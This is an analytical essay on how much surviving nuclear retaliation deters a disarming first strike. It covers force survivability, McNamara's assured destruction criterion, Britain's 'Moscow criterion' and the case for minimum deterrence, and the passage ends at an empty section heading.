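# How Much Surviving Nuclear Retaliation Deters a Disarming First Strike

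## What a disarming first strike must achieve

A disarming first strike, which some strategists call a "splendid" first strike, is an attack meant to destroy or disable all, or nearly all, of a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival can use them. No state has ever tried one against a nuclear-armed opponent. The usual explanation is fear of retaliation, since a handful of missed weapons could kill millions of the attacker's people. How many surviving weapons it takes to deter a leader has long been disputed. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, wanted enough to kill roughly a quarter of the Soviet population. Others have argued that the prospect of losing one city would deter any leader.

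Attacking a rival's nuclear forces rather than its cities is called counterforce, and a disarming strike is its most ambitious form. Damage limitation is less ambitious. The planner expects some retaliation and uses counterforce and missile defence to reduce it. Second-strike capability is the defender's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) made the classic case that this ability differs from the size of an arsenal. He noted that one outmoded bomb from an obsolete bomber might destroy a great many jets and missiles on the ground, so matching the enemy weapon for weapon is little evidence that a state could retaliate. The relevant measure is surviving retaliation, meaning the warheads that outlast the first strike, receive a launch order, get past defences and explode on the attacker's territory.

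Competition over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, has made this subject more urgent. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, see serious danger in a race driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A state that holds this belief and fears its rival's lead may consider preventive war, fighting now because it expects to be in a weaker position later. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states in that position have gone to war before, but calls it hard to imagine that China or the United States would attack a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. The leading state may also be tempted to use AGI to disable its rival's arsenal and then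 attack before anyone catches up. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, take seriously, without endorsing, the possibility that AGI could disable an arsenal.

### Where the warheads are

Most nuclear forces rely on some mix of silos, submarines, mobile launchers and bombers, and each gives an attacker a different problem.

A silo is a hardened underground tube that holds one missile. Its location is known, but Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, notes that destroying it takes almost a direct hit, preferably with a nuclear weapon. How many warheads that hit destroys depends on how many the missile carries. The United States puts one warhead on each of its 400 silo-based missiles, so an attacker has to use at least one warhead for each one it destroys. Russia's old SS-18 can carry up to ten, and one accurate hit would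 destroy them all. The attacker's missiles may also carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. One such missile can threaten up to ten silos, according to Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, the annual survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

Submarines are vulnerable once found, but they are hard to find. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, gave the reasons in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles. Seawater is almost opaque to radar, and although low-frequency sound travels a long way, the ocean distorts it and adds noise of its own. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Missing even one could leave an attacker facing 80 to 100 warheads, because an American missile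 submarine has room for 20 missiles and SIPRI estimates an average of four or five warheads on each. Submarines are only this hard to find at sea, however. Britain has four missile submarines and normally keeps one on patrol, with about 40 warheads aboard. An attacker who caught the others in port would still face those 40.

Mobile launchers are trucks that carry and fire missiles. Russia and China rely on them, while the United States, Britain and France have none. The trucks are easy to destroy, so their survival depends on the attacker not knowing where they are. Crews park under netting or bridges and in tunnels, and they move in short bursts, at night or under cloud. China has about 132 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles. An attacker would need to know the current position of every one of them, deep inside hostile territory, while also tracking the submarines. Whether AI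 could do this is disputed.

Bombers are the easiest nuclear forces to destroy in a first strike because they spend most of their time on airfields. Wohlstetter cited congressional hearings showing that American bombers flew an average of 31 hours a month in 1956, or about four percent of the time, and some of those flights carried no bombs. Bombers are still vulnerable on the ground. In 2025, conventionally armed Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's strategic bombers, and SIPRI now counts about 60, down from 67. But bomber crews can take off on a warning and turn back if it proves false, whereas a ballistic missile cannot be recalled after launch.

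A defender can also launch on warning, which means retaliating when sensors report an attack, before the attacking warheads land. Land-based missiles take a little under 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. If satellites and radars work and a leader decides quickly, the silos are empty by the time the attack arrives. Russia and the United States have long kept missiles on high alert for this purpose, and China appears to be building the same option. Kristensen and Korda report that, according to the US Defense Department, Chinese satellites can spot an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes, and ground radars can confirm the report.

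If the defender can launch on warning, accurate strikes on silos achieve little once the missiles have left, so the attacker must also blind the warning system or strike before the defender can act on a warning. Pimpale suggests that submarine-launched missiles on low, flat trajectories could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. Launch on warning also creates the risk of launching on a false alarm, and faster incoming weapons leave the defender less time to recognise one.

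### How many warheads there are

SIPRI estimates that the world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, of which about 9,745 were in military stockpiles and available for use. The rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. Stockpiled warheads are either "deployed", meaning on missiles or at bases with operational forces, or in storage and in need of preparation before use.

| State | Deployed | Stockpile | Total inventory | Main launchers |
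|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 | 400 silo missiles, 14 submarines, 65 bombers |
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 | 324 silo and mobile missiles, 13 submarines, 60 bombers |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 | 475 silo and mobile intercontinental launchers, 6 submarines, 20 bombers, shorter-range missiles |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 | 4 submarines, 50 aircraft |
| Britain | 120 | 225 | 225 | 4 submarines |
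| India | 12 | 190 | 190 | 88 land-based launchers, 48 aircraft, 3 submarines |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 | 126 land-based launchers, 36 aircraft |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 | 50 land-based missiles, 50 aircraft, 5 submarines |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 | Land-based missiles, number uncertain |

Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. These figures are estimates from outside government, and they are harder to check now that New START, the last treaty under which the United States and Russia declared their strategic deployments, has expired. It ended in February 2026 with no replacement.

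China's figures are the ones that are changing. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives about 600 warheads, slightly below the SIPRI number, with more in production. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the arsenal has more than doubled since 2019 and that the Pentagon expects it to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. Zhang interprets the Chinese sources as showing an old strategy of sizing the force to whichever country the leadership regards as its main adversary, while many in Washington see a rapid push for parity with the United States.

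For a disarming strike, the gap between China's 34 deployed warheads and its total of 620 may matter more than the growth of its arsenal. SIPRI attaches considerable uncertainty to the figure of 34, but most Chinese warheads are evidently in storage, away from their launchers. An attack in calm times would therefore face a few dozen ready weapons, plus whatever China could recover from storage sites afterwards. After several weeks of crisis, the same attack would face loaded missiles, dispersed launch trucks and more submarines at sea. So the odds look best to an attacker in calm times, when most leaders would have no reason to attack. Preventive war is the exception, because the attacker could choose to start it during such a period.

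### From first strike to retaliation

Wohlstetter described six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate the defences there, and destroy its targets despite shelters or evacuation. The five wartime hurdles reduce to four: a warhead must survive, somebody must order its launch, and the warhead must get past defences and explode on a target.

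Surviving weapons still need a launch order, which depends on people and communications. As far as is publicly known, only the president can give that order in the United States, which Goldstein and Salib identify as a possible single point of failure. More than 150 systems support the decision and carry it to the forces. States have prepared for an attack that cuts such links and leaves intact missiles without instructions. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", a message from the prime minister for the commander to open after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, better known as Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if an attack wiped out the national leadership.

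Retaliating warheads must next get past missile defences. Strategists call the share that gets through "leakage". Lalwani expects American defences to cope with a lone intercontinental missile but to do far worse against a barrage, and decoys make interception harder. The weapon itself must also work. Russia's new Sarmat missile has had far more failed test launches than successful ones, so the tables overstate the value of a warhead on such a missile.

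Multiplying the filters together gives the average number of warheads that explode on the attacker's territory:

*expected explosions = warheads at the start × share that survives × share launched × share that gets past defences × share that explodes on target*

In a hypothetical example, a defender has 600 warheads and a first strike destroys 95 percent of them, leaving 30. Launch orders reach 90 percent of those, so 27 take off. The attacker's missile defences stop half, and 80 percent of the remainder work as designed. The attacker should still expect about eleven nuclear explosions on its territory, even with missile defences far better than any that exist against a large attack.

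Because the shares multiply, halving any one of them halves the result. Pimpale therefore treats missile defence as a partial substitute for a thorough first strike, since the attacker has to find fewer weapons if its interceptors can stop more of those that survive. A defender can likewise make up for weakness at one filter by strengthening another, for instance by adding decoys when its silos become easier to hit.

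The average number of surviving warheads can mislead, however, because warheads tend to survive or be destroyed in batches. Suppose an attacker has a 90 percent chance of sinking the one British submarine on patrol, which carries 40 warheads, and destroys everything else in port. On average four warheads survive, but the actual result is either none, nine times in ten, or all 40, one time in ten. Strategists would call the second outcome a common-cause failure, where a single error, such as one undetected submarine or one wrong assumption, lets many warheads survive together.

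### How much damage, and how likely

The submarine example raises two questions that people often treat as one: how much damage would make an attack not worth it, and how likely that damage has to be.

Wohlstetter disputed the journalist Richard Rovere's claim that even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would appeal only to an insane adventurer. The claim is plausible if all ten bombs would go off over Soviet cities, but Wohlstetter replied that they would probably never get there. Even if the bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater, he put a bomber's chance of surviving the attack directed at it at around one in a million. He also doubted that ten delivered bombs would do intolerable harm to a country with modest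 civil defence, but one could reject that objection and still accept his argument about the bombers.

Formal models routinely separate the size of a possible loss from its probability. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the race to AGI with a nuclear standoff. In its nuclear case, the threshold for striking first rises in proportion to the destruction the war would cause, and rises further as the probability of a successful first strike falls towards zero. A leader may therefore hold back because the possible loss is enormous, even if unlikely, or because a smaller loss is nearly certain.

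The likelihood of retaliation is at least partly an engineering matter and depends on sensors, silos, interceptors and the habits of submarine crews. The attacking leader judges how much harm would be too much. Strategists use the term "unacceptable damage" for the level of expected harm at which that leader would rather not attack. The defender has to build a force around that level but can only estimate it.

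## How governments have measured unacceptable damage

The most influential estimate of unacceptable damage came from the Pentagon under Robert McNamara, which called its criterion "assured destruction". This required the United States to have enough weapons left after a Soviet first strike to destroy fixed shares of the Soviet population and industry. Other nuclear states have measured unacceptable damage in cities or command bunkers, or have published no figure.

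### McNamara's criterion

An early version of the criterion appears in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* (Gordon, 1963). Kermit Gordon, the budget director, wanted to slow the purchase of Minuteman, the new silo-based missile. He took the criterion from a draft McNamara had written a month earlier. It required the United States to be able to destroy 150 cities, 30 percent of the Soviet population (68 million people), half of Soviet industry, and the government and its military controls.

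A year later, in a December 1964 memorandum to President Johnson, the US Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, McNamara proposed lowering the share of the population to a quarter and raising the share of industry to more than two-thirds. By 1968 the Pentagon had settled on 20 to 25 percent of the population and half of industry. Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had both worked in its Systems Analysis Office, gave those figures in a 1971 book that the US State Department's *Editorial Note* summarises. *Assured Destruction* (2011), an Arms Control Wonk article by Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security think tank, describes the change as a small downward adjustment from 25 to 30 percent of the population and two-thirds of industry. That is roughly right, although the industrial share had risen from half before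 it fell back.

McNamara admitted in 1964 that nobody could say precisely how much destruction would deter. He thought it reasonable to assume that losses on this scale would destroy the Soviet Union as a national society, and he called them "intolerable punishment to any industrialized nation". His arithmetic was also approximate, since he gave a quarter of the population as 55 million people, which implies a total of 220 million, while the tables in the same memorandum assume 240 million. Enthoven and Smith later called the criterion a "judgment" by McNamara that the president, Congress and apparently the public accepted, and their description mentions no evidence about Soviet leaders.

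### Why the number was about a quarter

A table in the 1964 memorandum helps explain these figures. In it, McNamara's staff estimated how many Soviet citizens would die, and how much industry the country would lose, if different numbers of one-megaton warheads exploded over Soviet cities. They made separate estimates for the existing Soviet fallout shelters, which they thought minimal, and for a nationwide shelter programme.

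| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet deaths, existing shelters | Soviet deaths, nationwide shelters | Industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 million (11%) | 17 million (7%) | 50% |
| 200 | 46 million (19%) | 32 million (13%) | 65% |
| 400 | 68 million (28%) | 51 million (21%) | 74% |
| 800 | 94 million (39%) | 74 million (31%) | 77% |
| 1,200 | 109 million (45%) | 87 million (36%) | 79% |
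| 1,600 | 118 million (49%) | 95 million (39%) | 80% |

The first 100 warheads would destroy half of Soviet industry. Doubling the attack from 400 to 800 warheads would add only about ten percentage points to the share of the population killed and three to the share of industry destroyed. Past about 850, each additional warhead would fall on a town of fewer than 20,000 people. The curve of damage against number of warheads bends at around 400, and strategists came to call this bend the "knee".

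Enthoven and Smith's later version starts higher. They estimated that 100 megaton-equivalents would kill 37 million people, or 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. With 200, the shares would rise to 21 and 72 percent. They too found sharply diminishing returns beyond 200.

The curve bends because of where Soviet citizens lived. According to another table in the 1964 memorandum, the 100 largest Soviet cities held 24 percent of the population and 64 percent of industry, and the largest 150 held 27 and 69 percent. McNamara's criterion of a quarter of the population and two-thirds of industry therefore nearly matches the shares in those cities. When his staff compared missiles with bombers, they assigned each type of weapon to attack about 150 cities, which they expected to contain those same shares. The criterion fell at the point on the curve where extra warheads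 began to add little damage, whereas a threshold based on studying Soviet leaders could have fallen anywhere on it.

A Soviet planner would have needed fewer warheads to kill the same percentage of the enemy's population. A quarter of Americans lived in the ten largest urban areas, so 100 Soviet warheads of ten megatons each, the yield McNamara's staff assumed, would have killed 88 million people, or 42 percent of the population.

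In comments later published by the US State Department, Carl Kaysen, a deputy national security adviser, noted in 1963 that the Pentagon's reasons for its missile force kept changing while the planned number of missiles stayed much the same. The Pentagon had justified the force as counterforce in 1961, as a way to limit damage to the United States in 1962, and as assured destruction in 1963. Over those three years, the planned number of ballistic missiles went from 1,987 to 2,163 to 1,972, while the list of Soviet targets got shorter. Kaysen thought the totals might be the lowest that the armed services would accept. He expected Enthoven to respond to his criticism by changing the rationale again and keeping the figures.

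Kaysen also asked how much destruction was enough, and how certain it had to be. Under expected conditions, a force with 1,200 Minuteman missiles would kill 71 percent of the Soviet population, and a force with 950 would kill 68 percent. The case for the extra 250 missiles was stronger under pessimistic conditions, where the shares were 30 and 25 percent, but those conditions required six separate things to go wrong. Kaysen calculated that even if each bad outcome was as likely as the expected one, all six would happen together one time in 64. This assumes the six are independent, and a common cause would make the pessimistic case more likely. Even so, a planner who insures against every unlikely combination of failures can justify almost any number of missiles.

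Gordon also reported that, under expected conditions, the forces planned for 1969 would meet the goal without any Minuteman missiles. They would kill 115 million people (half the Soviet population) and destroy 57 percent of Soviet industry.

### What the criterion was for

Njolstad (1994), in *In Search of Superiority*, separates what a government announces about nuclear weapons from what it buys and how it plans to use them. Assured destruction was mainly a rule for buying weapons and a public explanation of why the United States had them. It was a poor guide to targeting. McNamara wrote in 1964 that once about 400 warheads had reached Soviet cities, further attacks on cities would add little, and the remaining weapons might be more useful against Soviet forces that had not yet launched.

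Once the United States could meet the criterion, the military services lost their simplest argument for buying more offensive weapons. They could still ask for more, but had to justify them as a way to limit damage to Americans. McNamara then argued that the Soviet Union could cancel most such efforts by adding missiles, at lower cost.

The Air Force proposed a new bomber, and a force of 200 would have cost between $8.9 billion and $11.5 billion over five years. McNamara's staff calculated that the missiles he had already authorised could still kill 105 million people and destroy 78 percent of industry after a Soviet first strike. Attacking cities with the existing bombers as well would add 10 to 15 million deaths and one or two percentage points of industrial damage. McNamara saw no case for buying a new bomber to attack cities.

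He used the argument again the following year. In the US Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), he again refused both full development of the bomber and the Army's request to deploy a national missile defence. The services had proposed spending $50.5 billion over five years, and he recommended $27.3 billion. Krepon quotes McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser at the time, on the earlier decision to buy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Bundy recalled 1,000 as a number that Congress would find acceptably large, when the Air Force wanted anywhere from 2,400 to 10,000.

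This history suggests that the criterion had to be high enough to look safe but low enough that the United States already met it. A number chosen for those reasons is weak evidence of how much damage a Soviet leader would have tolerated.

The best defence of McNamara's standard is that a careful defender should set the required level of damage too high. McNamara (1967), in *Mutual Deterrence*, argued that security depends on being able to cope with the worst plausible case. Building a few hundred unnecessary missiles wastes money, but building too few might lead to the destruction of the country's cities. On this view, it would have been reckless to look for the lowest level of damage that might deter.

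 Kaysen's objection still applies, because the worst plausible case has no natural limit. In practice the flattening curve supplied one.

### What 400 warheads would do

Writers who cite McNamara disagree about the damage from 400 warheads because he gave two estimates. In 1964 he wrote that they would kill nearly 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy almost three-quarters of industry. In his 1967 speech he said they would destroy over one-third of the population and half of industry.

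His staff revised the estimates between the 1964 table and the 1967 speech. The 1965 memorandum from the US Department of Defense used newer data to raise the estimated deaths from smaller attacks. It also measured industry by gross industrial product alone. The old index had combined gross industrial product with war industries, and because Soviet war industries stood close together, a few warheads appeared to destroy a great deal. The weapons in the 1967 speech also averaged more than a megaton each, while those in the 1964 table were assumed to be exactly one megaton.

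Part of the apparent relaxation from two-thirds of industry to half may therefore come from the new index. The analysts probably changed the measure again later, because Enthoven and Smith report that 100 warheads would destroy 59 percent of industry, which is hard to reconcile with 400 destroying half.

The 1964 figures must include deaths from fallout, since nationwide shelters lower the toll from 68 million to 51 million, although Krepon describes the criterion as counting only immediate effects. About a decade after McNamara, military planners developed a shorthand that counted deaths from blast and prompt radiation but not from fire, according to *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues, 2001), a study for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group.

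Leaving out mass fires greatly lowers the estimated death toll. McKinzie and colleagues modelled an attack on Russian cities with the 192 warheads of one American submarine, all exploding in the air. A model of blast alone gives 35 million deaths, and one that adds mass fires gives 54 million. If everyone were inside reinforced concrete buildings, the blast would kill about 18 million.

The percentages also leave out social collapse. McNamara's stated aim was to destroy the Soviet Union as a viable society, but he measured this by deaths and lost industrial capacity. His count excluded people who would have died later because food, medicine or government had failed. A given number of warheads would therefore probably have done more damage than officially estimated.

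### The 2001 recalculation

McKinzie and colleagues also asked how many modern warheads it would take to threaten a quarter of each country's population. They used the 475-kiloton W88, which American submarines carry, and population data for 1999. They expected mass fires within nine kilometres of each explosion, so they drew a circle of that radius around each possible target. They then picked the most populous circles that did not overlap until these contained a quarter of the population.

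| Country | A quarter of the population | Warheads needed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 64.7 million | 124 |
| Russia | 38.0 million | 51 |
| China | 320.3 million | 368 |
| Britain | 14.1 million | 19 |
| France | 14.4 million | 25 |
| Germany | 20.4 million | 33 |
| Italy | 14.5 million | 21 |
| Spain | 9.8 million | 20 |
| Canada | 7.1 million | 11 |
| All NATO members | 188.7 million | 300 |
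| North Korea | 5.5 million | 4 |
| Iran | 16.0 million | 10 |
| Iraq | 5.2 million | 4 |
| Syria | 3.5 million | 2 |
| Libya | 1.3 million | 2 |

The Russian figure looks tiny beside McNamara's 400, even after allowing for the size of the weapons. Planners compare warheads of different sizes in "equivalent megatons", because the area that a blast destroys grows more slowly than the explosive power:

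*equivalent megatons = (yield in megatons)^(2/3)*

A W88 counts as about 0.61 equivalent megatons by this formula, so 51 of them total about 31. Russia has fewer people than the Soviet Union had, which explains some of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from the method, which counts everyone inside a nine-kilometre circle as threatened and assumes that every warhead arrives and that fires spread across the whole circle.

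In the submarine scenario, 192 of the same warheads killed 35 million Russians by blast alone, still less than a quarter of the population. That attack was less efficient, because the missiles could reach only European Russia and each had to drop its eight warheads fairly close together. Even so, the claim that 51 warheads would be enough depends heavily on counting deaths from fire. With those deaths included, the submarine's warheads comfortably exceed the criterion.

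The table also shows that the same percentage means very different losses in different countries. Four warheads would threaten a quarter of North Korea's population, while threatening a quarter of China's, or 320 million people, would take 368. If Chinese leaders would find the loss of 50 million people unbearable, McNamara's criterion overstates the loss needed to deter them by a factor of about six.

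### Britain and the Moscow criterion

Britain's patrolling submarine carries about 40 warheads, fewer than the 51 in the table for Russia. British officials spent decades asking whether a force of that size was enough. In *Unacceptable Damage* (2013), John Ainslie, a Scottish anti-nuclear campaigner, reconstructed their debate from declassified files. He begins with a military study group of the 1950s that developed the idea of "breakdown".

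The group tried to measure the social collapse that McNamara's percentages missed, which it called breakdown. It looked at which countries and cities had stopped functioning under bombing in the Second World War, and concluded that Japan had broken down before Hiroshima. It estimated that a nation would break down if an attack affected half of its population or three-quarters of its urban population. The people affected included many who survived. A city would break down when it lost 30 to 50 percent of its buildings.

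The idea was more realistic than a body count, but estimates based on it varied widely. One estimate for the Soviet Union was 300 to 500 one-megaton warheads. A lower threshold reduced that to between 100 and 200, and another calculation gave 17,670.

In 1959 a second group, which was planning the future British force, picked 40 cities. Destroying them would take 44 one-megaton warheads: four for Moscow, two for Leningrad and one for each of the others. About 38 million people would die. The group's chairman, Sir Robert Scott, thought the choice of 40 was arbitrary and proposed ten. The Royal Air Force considered ten too few, while the Treasury liked a low number because it was cheaper. Ministers settled on 15.

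In 1962 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the British government, set two thresholds for unacceptable damage. It judged that losing twenty major cities would be an unacceptable blow to the Soviet Union, and that losing the five largest, including Moscow, would put it at an unacceptable disadvantage to the United States. The lower threshold relied on the Soviet Union having a stronger rival, since Britain would only have to leave the country too weak to compete, not destroy it.

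Officials called the five-city version the "Moscow criterion". It suited the Polaris missile submarines that Britain was about to buy, since one on patrol could destroy Moscow, Leningrad and five or six other cities. Destroying twenty cities would take two submarines, and in 1964 the head of the navy used that threshold to argue, unsuccessfully, for building a fifth submarine.

Some officials thought even five cities were too many. Hermann Bondi, the defence ministry's chief scientific adviser, suggested in 1971 that the loss of Riga or Odessa would be enough for purely national purposes. He revised his paper after two colleagues objected. One asked whether he would like to explain to the French that Britain had designed its force for a 50 percent chance of destroying Riga. The other doubted that losing a couple of western cities would change the Soviet Union's standing against the United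 States.

Soviet missile defences around Moscow then changed the meaning of the criterion. In 1972 the chiefs of staff reasoned that the Soviet Union had defended what it valued most, so a force that could get through those defences could by definition inflict unacceptable damage. Hitting other cities might be enough, but this would be hard to prove. By the mid-1970s, the missiles of a single Polaris submarine in the Atlantic were no longer certain to get through. Britain was paying for Chevaline, an upgrade that would restore the ability to hit Moscow. In the meantime, the military proposed aiming at ten other cities. Stoddart's *Maintaining the 'Moscow Criterion'* traces this change to a recommendation of 1975–76. The defence ministry decided that five cities would be enough.

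In 1978 a group led by the diplomat Sir Antony Duff proposed three options for the force that would replace Polaris, one of which had two variants. Sir Ronald Mason, then the chief scientific adviser, led the companion study of weapons. Officials call the combined work the Duff-Mason report.

| Option | What Britain should be able to destroy |
|---|---|
| 1 | Soviet command centres, including bunkers, in and around Moscow |
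| 2 | Moscow, Leningrad and two other large cities |
| 3a | Ten cities, excluding Moscow |
| 3b | Thirty targets outside Moscow, with one warhead each |

For the city attacks in options 2 and 3a, the group required severe damage to 40 percent of the buildings, which would kill at least 40 percent of the people there. It considered option 1 the most reliable deterrent and option 3 the least, but believed that any of them would be adequate. This weakened the case for Chevaline, because two of the acceptable choices did not involve attacking Moscow. Officials persuaded the prime minister to withhold the report for six months from David Owen and Denis Healey, the two ministers most sceptical of the Moscow criterion.

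Owen, the foreign secretary, proposed a much lower threshold of one million dead. Michael Quinlan, a senior defence official, thought this too low by a factor of ten. Defence IQ's *Trident Strike Needed 'To Kill 10M Russians'* quotes his reply, which was partly about whether the Soviet Union would believe the threat. Retaliation would invite the destruction of Britain, and Quinlan doubted that Soviet leaders would expect a country to choose "incineration rather than subjugation" in order to inflict such limited damage. If he was right, a smaller threat deters less both because the damage would be smaller and because the attacker has more reason to think it a bluff. Owen could answer that a leader whose country has already suffered a nuclear attack may have little left to protect. When ministers discussed the Duff options that December, they thought all of them too destructive, but they still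 let the prime minister approach Washington about new missiles.

Ainslie argues that the wish for a particular weapon often influenced the choice of criterion. The navy had concluded in 1977, before the Duff group began work, that Trident was the best replacement for Polaris. Quinlan later admitted that in the early years officials had mostly worked out what the existing or intended force could do, and then considered whether that was enough. Kaysen made a very similar complaint about Washington.

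Britain has since become vaguer. According to RUSI's *Britain's Deterrent and the 'Moscow Criterion'*, no government has ever defined its "minimum" deterrent precisely. The UK government's *Trident Alternatives Review* (2013) set no minimum capability and instead described what each possible system could do. More recently, a witness to the UK Parliament questioned whether the Moscow criterion is still enough, since Britain might have to deter two or more nuclear states at once.

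### France, China, India and Russia

French strategists reasoned that a weaker country facing a stronger one needed to threaten only more damage than its conquest was worth, an approach they called "proportional deterrence". The Duff group considered a similar test for Britain, asking whether Soviet losses would outweigh the benefits of removing Britain from the scene and taking its resources. Basing the threshold on the value of the target seems right for a war of conquest. It works less well if the attacker wants something larger, such as victory in a wider war, because the attacker may then accept more damage than France is worth. In a 2020 speech President Emmanuel Macron spoke of inflicting "absolutely unacceptable" damage on an enemy state's political, economic and military centres, but he did not say how much damage that was.

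Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Its defence white papers describe a "lean and effective" force but do not specify how many cities that force should be able to destroy. If Zhang is right that China sizes its arsenal to its main adversary, it will need more warheads as American counterforce and missile defences grow, even if its view of unacceptable damage stays the same.

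India's official statement of January 2003 promises that retaliation for a nuclear first strike will be "massive and designed to inflict unacceptable damage", but it defines neither "massive" nor "unacceptable damage". That promise seems slightly inconsistent with India's commitment to a minimum deterrent, unless its leaders believe that a small number of warheads can do massive harm.

Russia's military doctrine of 2000 called for the ability to inflict a set level of damage on any aggressor under any circumstances, which implies that planners had a figure in mind, though the doctrine does not include one. The principles on nuclear deterrence that Russia published in 2020 refer to guaranteed unacceptable damage, also without giving a number.

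Governments have good reasons not to announce how much retaliation they think is enough to deter an attack. A government that announced a threshold of five cities would tell an attacker how many warheads it had to destroy or intercept. The government might also have to admit later that it could no longer destroy five cities.

### Guesses about an attacker

All of these criteria are defenders' guesses about how much damage an adversary's leader would accept, made with little evidence about that leader. In 1962 the Joint Intelligence Committee deliberately ignored psychological and political factors and ranked Soviet cities by population, economic importance, administration, military command and telecommunications. Those are good measures of what a city contributes to a state, but they are little help in predicting which losses would make a particular leader call off an attack.

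The British argument from Moscow's missile defences comes closest to using Soviet behaviour as evidence. But Quinlan thought the Soviet Union had built the defences against Britain, France and China, because the United States could easily overwhelm them. A state may defend a city partly because it is able to, and not only because it values the city. Even if Soviet leaders valued Moscow most, the threat of a much smaller loss might have deterred them.

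The same attack can count as unacceptable damage under one criterion but not another. In the earlier hypothetical example, the attacker suffered about eleven nuclear explosions. By McKinzie and colleagues' count, that is less than a tenth of the number needed to threaten a quarter of Americans. But under the British allocation of 1959, nine one-megaton warheads would have covered Moscow, Leningrad and the next three Soviet cities, enough to meet the Joint Intelligence Committee's lower threshold.

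McNamara wanted a level of damage that was sure to deter an attacker, and did not need to find the minimum that would. An attacker who expects to lose five percent of its population, well below his criterion, may still be deterred.

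## The argument that a few surviving warheads are enough

Many strategists think McNamara asked for far too much. They argue that a leader who expects to lose even a few cities will not attack, so a state is safe if it could retaliate with a few surviving warheads. The journalist Richard Rovere's argument about ten hydrogen bombs was an early example. Wohlstetter quoted it because he thought it expressed what almost everyone believed, from Winston Churchill to the leaders of both American parties. He also quoted the British physicist Patrick Blackett, who reasoned that if air power had abolished global war, the West should work out how little effort would keep it abolished.

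McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, gave the argument its best-known form in "To Cap the Volcano", a 1969 article in *Foreign Affairs*. He thought political leaders saw nuclear weapons quite differently from the analysts who calculated relative advantage in simulated wars. Boyd (2016), in *Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence*, quotes his central claim that a decision that brought one hydrogen bomb down on one of a country's own cities "would be recognized in advance as a catastrophic blunder". Bundy added that ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history, and a hundred on a hundred cities were unthinkable. He was still making the point in 1978, when he called analysts who set acceptable numbers of deaths "inhuman" (The Harvard Crimson, *Bundy Discusses Nuclear Weapons*). His testimony about American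 leaders deserves weight because he had watched two presidents deal with nuclear weapons, but he applied the same claim to Soviet leaders, whom he knew much less well.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz generalized the claim. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review of his work in The National Interest, quotes his view that a minimal deterrent "deters as well as a maximal one". He argued that if no state can be confident of disarming another, the relative sizes of their forces do not matter. In *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, a later debate in the same magazine about abolishing nuclear weapons, he added that arsenals could shrink to very small numbers without changing military relations between states, so long as each could still retaliate after a first strike.

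Jervis reached a similar conclusion in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979). Once both superpowers could retaliate, neither could protect its cities by having more weapons, so superiority no longer guaranteed victory. Jervis later wrote that neither side could win an all-out war because neither could protect itself in one.

Jervis thought that a state could escape the fear of devastation only if it had a first-strike capability, and Waltz's rule applies only to weapons that would survive. A state whose few warheads a rival could find can therefore take little reassurance from either argument.

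Minimum deterrence is the view that a small force is enough to deter a first strike if it could still destroy a few cities afterward. Existential deterrence is the bolder view that the mere possibility of nuclear retaliation deters, almost regardless of numbers. Proponents of minimum deterrence still have to check that the submarines are quiet and the launchers well hidden. This matters less for existential deterrence, but that view assumes a much more cautious attacker, one who will give up a large prize because of a small chance of losing a city.

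A few surviving warheads can deter a first strike only if the attacker would not accept the loss of a few cities for anything it hopes to gain. The warheads must reach those cities, and someone must be willing to order the launch while the attacker still has thousands of warheads. The attacker must also believe all of this before deciding whether to strike. Critics have disputed each of these assumptions.

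### What a few cities are worth

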